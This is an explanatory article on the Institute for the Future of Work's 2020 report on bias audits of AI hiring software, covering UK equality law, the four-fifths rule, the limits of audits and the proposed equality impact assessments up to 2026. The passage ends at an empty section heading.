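# The Institute for the Future of Work's 2020 report on AI in hiring and equality

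## What is the report, and what problem did it address?

*Artificial intelligence in hiring: Assessing impacts on equality* is a report on the software employers use to choose between job applicants and the checks they run on it for bias. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research charity, published it in April 2020. The report's main claim is that these checks are often inadequate. IFOW examined paid and free tools for auditing AI in recruitment, and found that an employer who relied on them could still break UK equality law. It proposed making such checks part of a wider equality impact assessment, a documented process for predicting, monitoring and acting on a decision's effects on different groups. The report includes a prototype of this assessment.

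Here, an automated hiring system is software that scores, ranks or filters job applicants, often with a model trained on past data. A technical audit statistically checks such a system's data or outputs for differences between groups. An auditing tool is the software or fixed method used to do the audit.

IFOW lists itself as the author. Logan Graham led the research, and IFOW elsewhere calls him a co-author but doesn't name the others. He later became special adviser on AI at 10 Downing Street.

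The report supported the work of IFOW's Equality Task Force, chaired by Helen Mountfield QC, a senior barrister. The idea for the Task Force came from *Equality through transition*, an earlier discussion paper by Imafidon, Thomas and colleagues. They pointed out that the Equality Act 2010 brought together statutes from the 1970s and 1990s, before anyone hired by machine learning, and that they knew of no court case dealing with the technique. The Task Force was asked to work out how equality and data protection law applied to such uses, and to find ways of advancing equality that did not depend on individuals bringing claims. IFOW noted when the work began that the members included a representative of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Because outsiders could rarely see how real systems reached their decisions, the group tested the law against invented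 companies. The first case in IFOW's *Machine learning case studies* is a hiring system. The Task Force published its own conclusions in *Mind the Gap* (2020), six months after the hiring report.

### How an automated hiring system works

IFOW's clearest description of the process is in *Algorithmic hiring systems* (2022), a later review of 36 mostly American tools. The simplest tools only match keywords. For a secretarial post, the software searches each CV for "secretary" and related words, and a manager handles the rest. More advanced systems predict how well each applicant would do the job.

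A predictive system starts with the employer's idea of a good hire. The employer and the developer build a profile of success from existing staff, for example by linking their performance records to their personality test results. Some employers use a ready-made profile instead. The developer then trains a model on past data to distinguish people who fit the profile from those who do not. Applicants supply the corresponding data when they send in a CV, answer questions on video or play short games, and the model turns each application into a score. A manager sees the scores, or a shortlist, and makes the final choice.

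In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019) used patents, marketing material and other public documents to study three products in use in the UK. One came from Pymetrics, an American vendor that had applicants play games drawn from neuroscience research. Its software converted their play into measures of cognitive, social and emotional traits and compared these with the results of top performers in the same role. For software developers, the traits it looked for included "delayed gratification" and "learning".

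A score of this kind measures how closely a candidate resembles people the employer already rates highly. The idea that a similar candidate will do the job well is a further assumption, and IFOW found no provider that said it later checked how its recommended hires had performed.

### Where past inequality gets in

Human choices shape each of these steps. In *An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), a briefing on the Task Force's findings, IFOW identified seven critical choices in the design and use of such systems and argued that existing inequality in the data could skew decisions at any of them.

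The trouble can begin with the profile of success. If managers have rated men more generously than women for years, those generous ratings count as merit in the profile. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues pointed out more generally that "best performing" and "fit" can be biased, however careful the later statistics are.

Training data can also make hiring tools unfair. Amazon abandoned a CV-scanning tool that favoured men, which IFOW attributed to too few examples of successful women in the data. According to Imafidon and colleagues, the tool marked down applications that contained references to "woman". In *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a hypothetical company that trains its tool on the people it previously hired for a role, all men in their mid to late forties, which could put everyone else at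 a disadvantage. Employers also have performance records only for the people they hired. They don't know how rejected applicants would have done, so the data cannot show whether they have been turning away good candidates from one group more often than from another.

Scoring adds its own errors, because software may measure some people less accurately than others. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues cited evidence that automated interviews using speech and facial recognition performed poorly for women of colour in particular.

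A manager making the final decision could in principle catch all this, but only by considering more than the score. In its more recent inquiries, the ICO found an employer whose chat-based assessment rated candidates green, amber or red. The regulator saw no evidence that the employer periodically reviewed the tool's decisions for bias. The employer also did not track how often its staff offered jobs to candidates rated red, so nobody could tell whether the human check had any effect.

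Some people never apply for a job because they never see the advert. In *We want to hear your views on how to protect and promote equality at work*, Anna Thomas, IFOW's director, described how a model that places job adverts might cause this. If men tend to click on adverts for hospital managers and women on adverts for care workers, a model trained to predict clicks will show more of the manager adverts to men and more of the care worker adverts to women.

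Deleting sex, race and similar characteristics from the data does not make a hiring system fair, because other data hold the same information. Vendors call this deletion "blinding", and it was the fairness measure they mentioned most often in IFOW's review. Race, sex and disability correlate with where people live, how they behave online, and their education and past jobs. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues repeat an example from HireVue, an American company that sells automated video interviews. If the top performers in a technical support role tend to speak slowly, and slow speech is more common among men, a model that rewards slow speech will favour men even though it has no record of anybody's sex.

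HireVue tested for such effects, removed the offending feature, retrained the model and tested again until the bias no longer showed. One of its patents also describes a check for hidden proxies. The software sorts people into clusters using only the remaining features, and if the clusters match a protected group, those features still reveal who belongs to it. Such testing requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. Most of the tools the ICO looked at therefore asked an optional demographic question at the end of the application, and employers used the answers to monitor for bias but not to make the decision.

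### What the Equality Act forbids

British law treats blatant exclusion separately from cases like the slow-speech example. The Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, including sex, race, age and disability. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others because of one of these. A system that deducted points for being a woman would discriminate directly. The Act allows an employer to justify direct discrimination only where the characteristic is age.

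Indirect discrimination, in section 19, concerns a "provision, criterion or practice" that looks neutral. A pass mark on an automated test would be a natural candidate. It amounts to indirect discrimination when:

- the employer applies the same pass mark to people outside the protected group, or would do so;
- it places the group at a particular disadvantage next to everyone else, or would do so;
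- the person bringing the claim suffers that disadvantage, or would; and
- the employer cannot show that the pass mark is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

Section 19 covers eight of the nine characteristics and leaves out pregnancy and maternity.

Indirect discrimination does not depend on the employer's intention or on the cause of the disadvantage. The Supreme Court settled the question of cause in *Essop* (2017), a case about a Home Office promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody had established. As the barristers' chambers Parklane Plowden explain in *The Supreme Court on Discrimination*, claimants must show that the practice put them and their group at a disadvantage, but not why. This matters for machine learning because a rejected applicant does not have to explain how the model works. The applicant still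 needs some evidence of how the rest of the group fared, which the employer usually holds.

The law has widened a little since IFOW's report. Fuller, Larter and Bell (2024) note in *Associative indirect discrimination* that a new section 19A lets people who suffer the same disadvantage as a protected group bring a claim even if they don't share its characteristic, provided the claim arose on or after 1 January 2024.

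In a real case, most of the argument would probably be about justification. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues set out the official code of practice, which requires the aim to be lawful, not discriminatory in itself, and "a real, objective consideration". Business needs and efficiency can qualify, but an employer whose sole aim is to cut costs cannot expect to pass. On proportionality, the tribunal weighs the discriminatory effect of the practice against the employer's reasonable needs. Wanting to sort thousands of applications quickly may well be a legitimate aim, but an employer that has never checked whether its scores predict job performance has little to weigh against the discriminatory effect. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues doubted that anyone could write this test into software, because nobody can list in advance the factors that will count.

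### The four-fifths rule

American regulators have a test that software can compute. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a hiring stage, and the impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. In IFOW's example, an employer invites 60% of male applicants to interview. To meet the rule, it must invite at least 48% of female applicants, since 48 ÷ 60 = 0.8. If it invited 45%, the ratio would be 0.75 and the employer would fail the test.

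UK law has no such threshold. Under the code of practice, a tribunal that uses statistics should compare the share of each group that the practice disadvantages. In IFOW's example, that means comparing 40% of the men with 52% of the women. Whether the gap is significant depends on the context, including the size of the pool.

### Why employers wanted audits, and why IFOW thought the matter urgent

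An employer who buys a hiring system takes on a legal risk that is hard to assess, because it is responsible for the hiring decisions but did not build the model and often cannot inspect it. An auditing tool could take the system's results and calculate a figure for each group. IFOW's press release, *Rush to Adopt New Tech Could Put Companies at Risk of Breaking Equality Law* (2020), described regular auditing, with adjustments where an audit found inequality, as the way to avoid breaches of the Equality Act. Auditing tools were easy to get. Pymetrics had released its own, audit-AI, as open-source software with the four-fifths check built in. In its early notes, the Task Force expected audits and impact assessments to become more important, both to employers who wanted less risk and to employees who wanted reassurance.

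It is hard to say how many British employers were in this position. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues quote an estimate that 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but that figure covers large American firms and includes software that only files applications. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, cite a count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources on the market, but the number of tools on sale is weak evidence of how many employers use them.

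The report came out a few weeks into the first Covid-19 lockdown. In its May newsletter, IFOW (2020) wrote that the pandemic had forced companies to switch quickly to remote working, and cited a finding by the consultancy EY that nearly half of top bosses across 45 countries were accelerating their plans to automate. The research firm Gartner polled 334 human resources leaders in mid-April, and Mackereth and Drage (2022) report that 86% of organisations were bringing in new virtual technology. Virtual technology includes ordinary video calls, so the poll shows how fast recruitment was moving online but not how much of it used automated scoring.

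IFOW's case for urgency depended less on such counts than on how widely a system could spread bias once in place. A model can repeat the same pattern for every applicant to every employer that uses it, while a prejudiced manager affects only the vacancies they fill. Thomas warned that the people responsible could be completely unaware of it, and that companies buying in haste were relying on off-the-shelf auditing tools, many of which "just aren't up to the job". Some MPs took up the concern almost immediately. UK Parliament (2020) lists thirteen signatures, the first dated 27 April, on a Commons motion that cited IFOW's research and objected that the most common auditing tools were importing American legal standards.

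## What did the report find wrong with bias audits?

IFOW reviewed the strengths and limitations of existing tools for auditing hiring software. It asked whether they would keep an employer within UK equality law and whether they met standards of good governance and best practice. This account relies on published summaries, the fullest of which is *Institute of Work* (2020) from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The summaries do not name the tools or explain how IFOW chose them. Pymetrics' audit-AI would have been an obvious candidate, but nothing confirms that IFOW looked at it. The summaries also give no counts, so it is hard to know how many tools words like "routinely" or "rarely" refer to.

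The Task Force's separate document, *Machine learning case studies*, describes three fictional cases covering hiring, targeted job adverts and staff monitoring. Their technical details are also fictional, and the document does not review auditing tools.

The study that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues presented in January 2020 is the closest match for evidence about named products. They looked at hiring products with bias checks built in or alongside, not at auditing tools in general. They chose HireVue, Pymetrics and the British platform Applied because all three claimed to tackle discrimination and had published enough to analyse. The researchers had no access to the trained models or the clients' data, and they did not test whether the products picked good employees. Their study is useful mainly for showing how vendors define bias and look for it.

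### What the tools mean by fairness

IFOW found that companies rarely made clear what their auditing tools were for or how they worked, and rarely said what they meant by fairness or bias. This is a practical problem for an employer, because statisticians have several definitions of fairness and a system can meet one while failing another. SCL's summary describes the definitions common in auditing tools as "necessarily narrow". Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues found three families of them in the products they studied:

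- Anti-classification: the model does not use group membership, or close proxies for it, when it scores people.
- Classification parity: some measure of the results is equal across groups. In these products the measure is the pass rate, and the four-fifths rule is a loose version of it.
- Calibration: a score means the same thing for every group. Of the men and women who score 70, for instance, the same share turn out to be good hires.

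Each of these leaves something out. Anti-classification applies to the model's inputs but not its outputs. Pass rates can be equal even when the wrong people passed. Calibration depends on the employer's record of who was a good hire, so even a perfectly calibrated score inherits any bias in managers' ratings. Some researchers would prefer to compare errors, such as the share of suitable candidates in each group whom the system rejects. That seems closer to what people mean by discrimination, but it requires data on rejected candidates that employers lack.

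The definitions of fairness can also conflict. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government advisory committee, gave an example in its review of algorithmic bias later in 2020. A bank might try to be fair by lending to equal shares of men and women, or by lending to equal shares of men and women who earn the same. Because men earn more on average, a bank that takes income into account cannot generally do both. If it lends to 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners, whatever their sex, and 60% of men and 40% of women are high earners, it will lend to 64% of men and 56% of women. To close that gap while still favouring high earners, it would have to treat men and women on the same income differently.

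In hiring, length of service can have the same role as income, because career breaks tend to make women's service shorter. An employer who learns only that an auditing tool "found no bias" does not know which of the two standards its hiring system met.

Even when a toolkit documents its measures, someone has to choose between them. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, two free toolkits, supply group statistics and algorithms for reducing bias, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that they leave the user to assemble the audit. When the Task Force began, IFOW (2019) had also noted that it was unclear how computer scientists' definitions of fairness related to equality law. Some definitions were based on fair procedure and others on fair outcomes, and either kind could underpin an auditing tool.

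### American assumptions

IFOW's most concrete finding is that auditing tools routinely rely on US assumptions about equality law. Among the products Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues studied, HireVue and Pymetrics, both American, checked their results against the US four-fifths rule, and Applied did not.

The difference matters in ordinary cases. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women take an employer's online test, and 300 of the men and 250 of the women pass. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83. Because that is above 0.8, a tool built around the four-fifths rule would report no adverse impact. But if women had passed at the men's rate, 50 more women would have passed.

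A British employment tribunal would instead compare the 75% of women who failed with the 70% of men who failed, and decide in context whether five percentage points is enough. The size of the pool matters a lot. If men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap this wide would occur by luck in only about one in 80 such tests. The gap is 2.5 standard deviations, and many auditors treat anything above two as a warning.

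The same calculation for smaller pools gives quite different results:

| Men and women tested | Men and women who pass | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 300 and 250 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 30 and 25 | 0.83 | 0.8 |
| 20 and 20 | 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

The largest pool passes the four-fifths rule but fails the two-standard-deviation test. The smallest does the reverse, although its gap of two people could easily be luck. Airlie Hilliard, a researcher at the auditing company Holistic AI, warned of such conflicts in *Regulating the robots* (2022), a guest post on IFOW's site, and added that many of these measures come from the United States and do not carry the same weight in Britain.

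Statistical significance would not settle the British case either, because the employer could still try to justify the test. An employer might win with an impact ratio of 0.7 if it had good evidence that the test predicts performance and had no less discriminatory way to get the same information, but without such evidence it could lose with a ratio of 0.83. The four-fifths rule can therefore falsely reassure a British employer or raise an alarm about a lawful practice.

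Bias audits can also differ from the code of practice over whom to count. Under the code, the comparison covers only the people whom the employer's practice affects, for better or worse. The tests in Pymetrics' patent used data from several of its customers and found no significant difference in the final score by age, gender or race, though some of the games showed differences by age and gender. A rejected applicant would normally compare their group with others who went through the same employer's process, but a good average across customers could hide a poor result at one of them.

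CDEI gave a similar warning. According to *Bias in algorithmic decision making*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the CDEI review, CDEI cautioned that many fairness tools were developed under US regulation and might not suit the UK. This agreement is not fully independent. IFOW writes in its *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that it shared its early research with the review's steering group, on which it was represented. IFOW also described the Data Justice Lab, the Cardiff group that studied the three products, as a partner. Readers can still check the central legal point against the Equality Act and its code.

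Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues thought data protection law might matter even more than equality law. At the time, applicants had rights to information about automated decisions and could object to some made without human involvement. They did not have to prove bias to use these rights. A vendor could pass every group comparison and still leave applicants unable to exercise these rights.

### A snapshot of one moment

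IFOW also found that auditing tools offer a "snapshot" of bias and do not evaluate a system's impact over time. For example, an audit in January covers only the model in use then and the people who have applied so far. By June, the employer may have raised the pass mark or attracted different applicants by advertising somewhere new.

The model may have changed too. CDEI explained how bias can grow when developers retrain a model on data that earlier versions helped to create. In its policing example, a model sends officers to areas with many past arrests, they make more arrests there, and the new figures seem to confirm the prediction. Similarly, a hiring system that favours people who resemble the current staff could produce more staff like them, and the developer may then use that workforce to define success in the next version.

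An audit can also be too narrow if it checks each stage of a hiring round only separately. Suppose an employer uses a CV sift, an online test and a scored interview, and 30% of the remaining men and 25% of the remaining women pass each stage. Each stage has an impact ratio of 0.83, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.58, because 27 of every 1,000 men who apply pass all three stages, compared with about 16 of every 1,000 women. Applied's reports would make this easier to notice because they show employers the demographic make-up of candidates at each stage.

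This is the simplest of IFOW's complaints to partly fix, because audits can be repeated, and IFOW recommended doing so regularly. Repeated audits would detect a falling pass rate for women. They would show whether the women who were hired did well, or whether women had stopped applying, only if the employer also collected those figures.

### Who gets left out

According to DiversityQ's *Rush to adopt new tech could see companies breaking equality law*, the report found that existing approaches to auditing did not adequately consider or prioritise effects on equality. A tool designed to detect bias can still miss these effects because it can only compare groups that somebody has defined and recorded, and the choice of groups is often narrow.

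The documents that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues studied divided people into men and women, age bands, and ethnic categories drawn from American demographics. The examples and validation tests did not cover disability, although it is a protected characteristic, or social class, which is not.

Pymetrics compared groups on one characteristic at a time, which can hide a problem affecting a combination of them. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and 40 white men, 20 white women, 20 Black men and 40 Black women pass. The pass rate is 30% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants. Audits by sex and by race would both give a perfect impact ratio of 1, even though white women and Black men pass at half the rate of white men and Black women. IFOW noted in 2019 that Britain's Equality Act also required people to show less favourable treatment because of a single characteristic,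 and that machine learning made this harder to untangle.

According to SCL, IFOW also argued that machine learning systems can pick out people who share traits the law does not protect and, over time, disadvantage them or exclude them from the labour market at scale. The group might be people whose answers to a personality test follow a certain pattern, and neither they nor the employer might ever know that they have this in common.

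CDEI gave accent, hairstyle, education and socio-economic status as more familiar examples. Some of these overlap with protected characteristics (hairstyle can be closely tied to race), so a rejected applicant may be able to claim indirect discrimination. Without such a link, the applicant may have no claim under the Act, however arbitrary the reason for rejection. In its 2022 review of hiring tools, IFOW said voice analysis software could discriminate by socio-economic background in this way.

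Human recruiters have prejudices about accents too, but they don't all have the same ones. Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which passes 30% of applicants. If the ten decisions are unrelated, the chance of rejection by all ten is about 3%. If all ten use the same model with the same pass mark, it is 70%, because one score decides all ten applications. Real cases will fall between these figures, since vendors often tailor models to each employer and human recruiters' decisions are partly related. CDEI thought that repeated rejection for reasons irrelevant to the job would feel "very much like systematic discrimination", and saw no obvious protection against it in the Act. An audit that covers only protected characteristics at one employer cannot detect it.

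### Finding bias and removing it

The last finding was that auditing tools were "not designed or equipped" to deal with many forms of bias, discrimination and inequality once they had detected them. Logan Graham, who led the research, described the problem this way in IFOW's *Regulating AI at work*.

The word "many" is important, because some tools do more than measure. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn include methods such as reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others. Besides HireVue's practice of removing offending features, one of its patents describes a method that changes what the model tries to minimise during training:

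total error = error for group A + error for group B + … + penalty

The method in the patent adjusts each group's error for the group's size, so that the model cannot do well merely by being accurate about the majority. The penalty is zero if the model meets the four-fifths rule and otherwise a number the user chooses. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues were unconvinced because the patent contained no results showing that the method worked. They also argued that as developers add more groups and penalties, each one counts for less and the model may fail to settle on a useful solution.

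These methods change the model, but the cause of the gap may lie elsewhere. CDEI described two possible causes. The hiring process may be misjudging people, in which case correcting it makes hiring fairer and more accurate. Or it may be accurately measuring something, such as a particular kind of experience, that past injustice has made rarer in one group. The employer could then drop the requirement and pay for training, though that may not be feasible for a highly specialist role. Either cause could produce an impact ratio of 0.7, so choosing a remedy requires knowledge of the job and a decision about who should bear the cost.

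Some technical fixes could also create a new legal problem. The simplest way to equalise pass rates is to give women a lower pass mark than men, which treats individual men less favourably because of their sex. Freshfields notes CDEI's warning that some methods of reducing bias risk positive discrimination, which the Equality Act generally prohibits. A British employer using an American tool that adjusts scores to meet the four-fifths rule could therefore replace possible indirect discrimination with direct discrimination.

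### The case for narrow audits

These audits are useful partly because they are narrow. Two auditors who apply the same formula to the same data will get the same impact ratio. An employer can compare this year's figure with last year's, or one vendor's with another's, provided the hiring stages and applicants are similar. The calculation costs almost nothing once the employer has the demographic data. The alternative under British law, a judgement about proportionality, is slower and more expensive, and reasonable people may disagree about the answer.

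Measurement can also reveal bias that well-meaning employers miss. CDEI advised organisations that using data to measure bias was the best way to make decisions fairer, and that assuming there was none was "a highly unreliable approach". It added that software is in some ways easier to examine than a person, because an auditor can change one part of an application and see how the result changes. The Applied platform hides candidates' identities, splits applications into parts, has several people score each part and presents charts of the results by group. These are sensible precautions, but without formal tests the employer has to spot any bias by eye, and can easily overlook a gap between 30% and 25% or put it down to chance.

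IFOW's own descriptions of its conclusion vary in strength. The report's web page called the tools "often inadequate", the press text at the time called them "not fit for purpose", and IFOW's *What we do* page later said that tools designed to prevent workplace inequality "do not work". The mildest version fits the findings best, because most of them describe what an audit leaves out, which does not make its measurements wrong. IFOW did not recommend that employers stop auditing. It concluded that audits would be of limited use for promoting equality unless they addressed relevant questions about equality and formed part of a wider impact assessment.

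## What did the report propose instead, and was it taken up?

IFOW proposed keeping technical audits but making them part of an equality impact assessment (EIA). British public bodies already write such assessments for their own policies. The ICO's *Recruitment and selection policy EQIA*, for example, is a table organised by protected characteristic. Staff record any likely impact on people with each characteristic, what they will do about it, whether this will reduce or remove the impact, and by when.

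IFOW's prototype adapted the idea to hiring software. The charity had been moving in this direction for some time. Imafidon and colleagues had suggested a "fairness impact assessment" because it was difficult to get employers to explain and justify their software's decisions.

IFOW built the prototype around four choices that people make when they design or buy a hiring system. SCL lists them as the selection of:

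- the AI system;
- the data used to train it;
- the outcome it predicts; and
- the variables it uses to make the prediction.

Before deploying the system, the employer assesses its risks and likely effects. Once the system is in use, the employer checks that it complies with the law, looks at the actual outcomes for different groups, and considers what it could improve at each of the four points. An impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not its cause. The employer is more likely to find something it can change by examining the choices behind the gap.

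### The four choices in an invented example

To illustrate the method, suppose a parcel company wants software to screen applicants for depot supervisor jobs. It tries the software on last year's applications, from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the software passes 400 men and 340 women. The impact ratio is the women's pass rate divided by the men's, or 34% ÷ 40% = 0.85. This is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so an auditing tool built around that rule would report no problem.

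The company first considers its choice of system. Last year its managers sifted the same applications by hand and passed 380 men and 370 women, so the software would widen the gap from one percentage point to six. This comparison with past results comes from *Data-driven tools in recruitment guidance*, which the Recruitment and Employment Confederation (the trade body for British recruiters) wrote with CDEI. According to the guidance, an employer who wants to buy a tool despite signs of bias will probably struggle to justify it without evidence that the tool tests for attributes the job requires and that no alternative measure exists. The parcel company should therefore try other products, or a short exercise based on the job, before going further.

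The vendor trained the model on data from 600 past supervisors, 540 men and 60 women. With so few women, the model has mostly learned what successful men have in common, and the same patterns may not hold for women. The company could look for more records or decide that it doesn't have enough data to use a predictive model.

The choice of outcome matters most. The model predicts who will stay for two years. Of the supervisors, 70% of the men stayed that long, but only 50% of the women did. Exit interviews show that most of the women who left did so because the company refused them part-time hours. The model therefore gives female applicants lower scores because of a problem the company created. An audit that compared the model's predictions with the staff records could still find it perfectly accurate. The company could predict first-year performance instead, and it could also offer part-time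 hours.

Finally, the company looks at the variables, one of which is each applicant's longest unbroken spell of employment. Career breaks tend to shorten this. The vendor retrains the model to predict first-year performance without the variable, and it now passes 390 men and 375 women. If the new model predicts performance about as well as one that includes the variable, the company has little reason to put it back. If it predicts much worse, the company has to decide whether the variable's predictive value justifies its effect on women.

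If the company had examined the variables before it examined the outcome, it could easily have kept unbroken employment, which probably looked useful because it helped to predict who would stay.

After launch, the company tracks pass rates, the performance of the people it hires and whether women have stopped applying. It also decides in advance what would make it suspend the software and who can order the suspension. A good technical auditor might have found the weak training data and tested the model without the suspect variable. But an auditor cannot change the company's policy on part-time work, and would have no reason to ask about it if the company had requested only an impact ratio.

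### The other recommendations

IFOW also addressed recommendations to technology companies, industry bodies, unions and policymakers. According to DiversityQ, it wanted employers to consult their workforce and any affiliated union about a hiring tool's effects before deploying it. Staff know which parts of a job a questionnaire misses, and at the parcel company they could have explained why women were leaving. However, applicants have the most at stake, and existing staff are people the employer has already accepted. The Recruitment and Employment Confederation and CDEI suggest also speaking to groups that represent disabled and older people. They note that an employer may have too little data on disabled applicants for useful statistics, so these conversations may be the main way to find a problem.

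IFOW said professional and industry standards for auditing tools were urgently needed. It also wanted the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ICO to publish detailed guidance on how equality and data protection law apply to AI hiring systems, and argued for a wider review of regulation. Developers need to know what the law requires while they are designing a product, and a tribunal ruling years later is too late.

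The most ambitious recommendation was that the assessment should aim to exceed the legal minimum. IFOW argued that this would reduce the risk of claims, build trust and set norms for an industry that was still forming. It would also cover harms to groups the Equality Act does not protect. Aiming only for the minimum is also impractical, because the law sets no numerical threshold and an employer cannot know how much is just enough.

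### From a prototype to a proposed law

IFOW said it planned to develop and pilot the prototype, and it announced a consultation for late May 2020. No results from a pilot appear to have been published. The report's entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI lists no use cases, though this is weak evidence by itself because the catalogue relies on users to submit them.

IFOW moved quickly to a larger proposal. That October, the Equality Task Force called for an Accountability for Algorithms Act in *Mind the Gap*. The hiring report had recommended that employers assess equality impacts. The Act would have required it, above a threshold based on risk and context, and for decisions throughout working life, including pay and promotion. It would have covered developers and others in the supply chain as well as employers. IFOW's briefing set out the main parts:

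- Developers and employers would have to evaluate a system's effects on equality in advance, keep doing so while it was in use, and make reasonable adjustments.
- They would have to disclose summaries of their assessments, and employers would have to report the purposes and outcomes of decisions made with algorithms.
- Unions and other groups would have a right to know how an employer's use of data affected equality, and workers would have a right to be involved in developing and applying systems.
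- A new forum of regulators could demand a full assessment, with its sources and methods, and suspend an algorithm while it investigated.

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020), a response to CDEI's review of bias, Anna Thomas explained why IFOW wanted binding rules. She had advised on the review and supported its findings, but thought it should have recommended legislation. She wrote that voluntary guidance and self-regulation "have not worked" and that even statutory guidance would not be enough.

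The proposal found some support in Parliament. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, an informal group of MPs and peers, made an Accountability for Algorithms Act its first recommendation in *The New Frontier*, published in November 2021. This support was not fully independent, since the group drew on IFOW's research and had endorsed its Good Work Charter.

Ministers were less committed. According to IFOW, the government promised in May 2021 to consider "fresh governance structures", and its AI Strategy that September listed cross-sector rules as one of three possible approaches. Parliament has not passed the Act.

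### From equality to good work

In 2021 IFOW also published a policy briefing on algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), which cover more than effects on equality. It presented them as a general framework for holding organisations accountable for algorithmic decisions. At the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings algorithmic impact assessments APPG event*, a Canadian official described that government's experience with mandatory AIAs. The chair, Lord Clement-Jones, had based a private member's bill on the Canadian system. Both the Canadian rules and his bill covered the public sector, so neither would have applied to the parcel company.

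The closest successor to the 2020 prototype was a project to write an AIA protocol specifically for hiring systems. The Institute for the Future of Work reviewed hiring tools for the project and found it was not always clear what providers were doing about fairness or how their procedures related to equality law.

IFOW later broadened its main assessment. On 23 March 2023, with support from the ICO's grants programme, it published the *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, which covers ten dimensions of good work. IFOW explained that its research on equality and technical auditing had led it to algorithmic impact assessments, and that further work had convinced it to look beyond discrimination. An employer assessing a hiring tool would still examine who gets the job, but for software that allocates shifts it might also look at stress, pay or autonomy.

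The process differs from the prototype. An employer first records its decisions about the system's design and use, then judges whether they warrant a full assessment. If they do, it documents how it involved workers, what risks they identified, how it will reduce those risks and how it will monitor the results. IFOW also encourages employers to set up a permanent workplace forum, where workers' representatives and managers with legal responsibility review systems and hear challenges. The process still includes a technical audit, but the auditor must now explain it well enough for workers to scrutinise it. IFOW acknowledged that it gave no specifications for choosing a good auditor, so the gap in standards it had called urgent in 2020 remained.

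The wider scope helps people who already have jobs more clearly than it helps applicants. Rejected candidates are not members of a workplace forum, and equality is now only one of the ten subjects the forum has to cover. *From Human Resources to Human Rights*, an academic paper on impact assessments for hiring algorithms, also broadens the assessment but still focuses on the applicant. It considers effects on five rights: work, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, free expression and free association.

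IFOW has done more to put the 2023 assessment into use than it did with the prototype. It planned to support and refine the assessment through a "Sandbox" for trials with employers, and the OECD's entry for the assessment invited organisations to discuss pilots. IFOW's *GWAIA* (2024), a guide developed for the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, equips union representatives to carry out the process. An accompanying document explains how to use it in collective bargaining. This could give the process some force without legislation, but only where a union is strong enough to insist on it. None of this yet shows that an employer has changed a hiring system because of an assessment.

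### What UK law and guidance ask of employers in 2026

A private employer in Britain can still buy and use a hiring system without carrying out an EIA. The Equality Act leaves private employers to decide how to avoid discriminating. The Recruitment and Employment Confederation and CDEI came closest to IFOW's position when they "strongly recommended" an EIA for tools likely to have a significant impact on decisions, particularly when there are many applicants.

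Public bodies have a further duty to give due regard to eliminating discrimination. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, includes a checklist for meeting this duty. An organisation should not use an AI system that it expects to cause unlawful discrimination. If the system could disadvantage some groups, the organisation should look for ways to reduce the disadvantage. If monitoring reveals unforeseen harm, it should act promptly, which may mean no longer using the system. IFOW proposed a very similar sequence for all employers.

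Data protection law requires an employer to complete a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. This assessment covers much of the same ground as an equality impact assessment, and the recruiters' guidance suggests combining the two.

The rules on fully automated decisions have loosened since 2020. Previously, an employer could reject someone by software alone only in limited circumstances, such as when the decision was necessary for a contract or the applicant had given explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier to make such decisions, according to Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026). Employers must still provide safeguards, including a timely way for candidates to contest a decision.

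Many employers may not realise that these safeguards apply to them. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026. It concluded that many were probably using software to make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and had fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings cannot show how common the problem is nationally. But volunteers are probably more confident about their practices than other employers, which makes the result more worrying.

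The ICO also found good practice among employers, many of whom said they asked developers about bias testing, ran trials or monitored results, in some cases with monthly reviews. It expects employers to continue this and to be open about how accurate their tools are. But it did not fully explore how employers used personal data to train systems by defining a "good" candidate, or how accurate the tools were, having covered both in a 2024 report. The latest findings therefore cover human review and transparency in more depth than the training data and outcomes that IFOW wanted employers to examine.

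The ICO published draft guidance alongside its report. The law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) called the report a strong signal that enforcement may follow. Enforcement would put pressure on employers to provide data protection safeguards, but an employer could provide all of them without doing an EIA.

### Would the assessment work?

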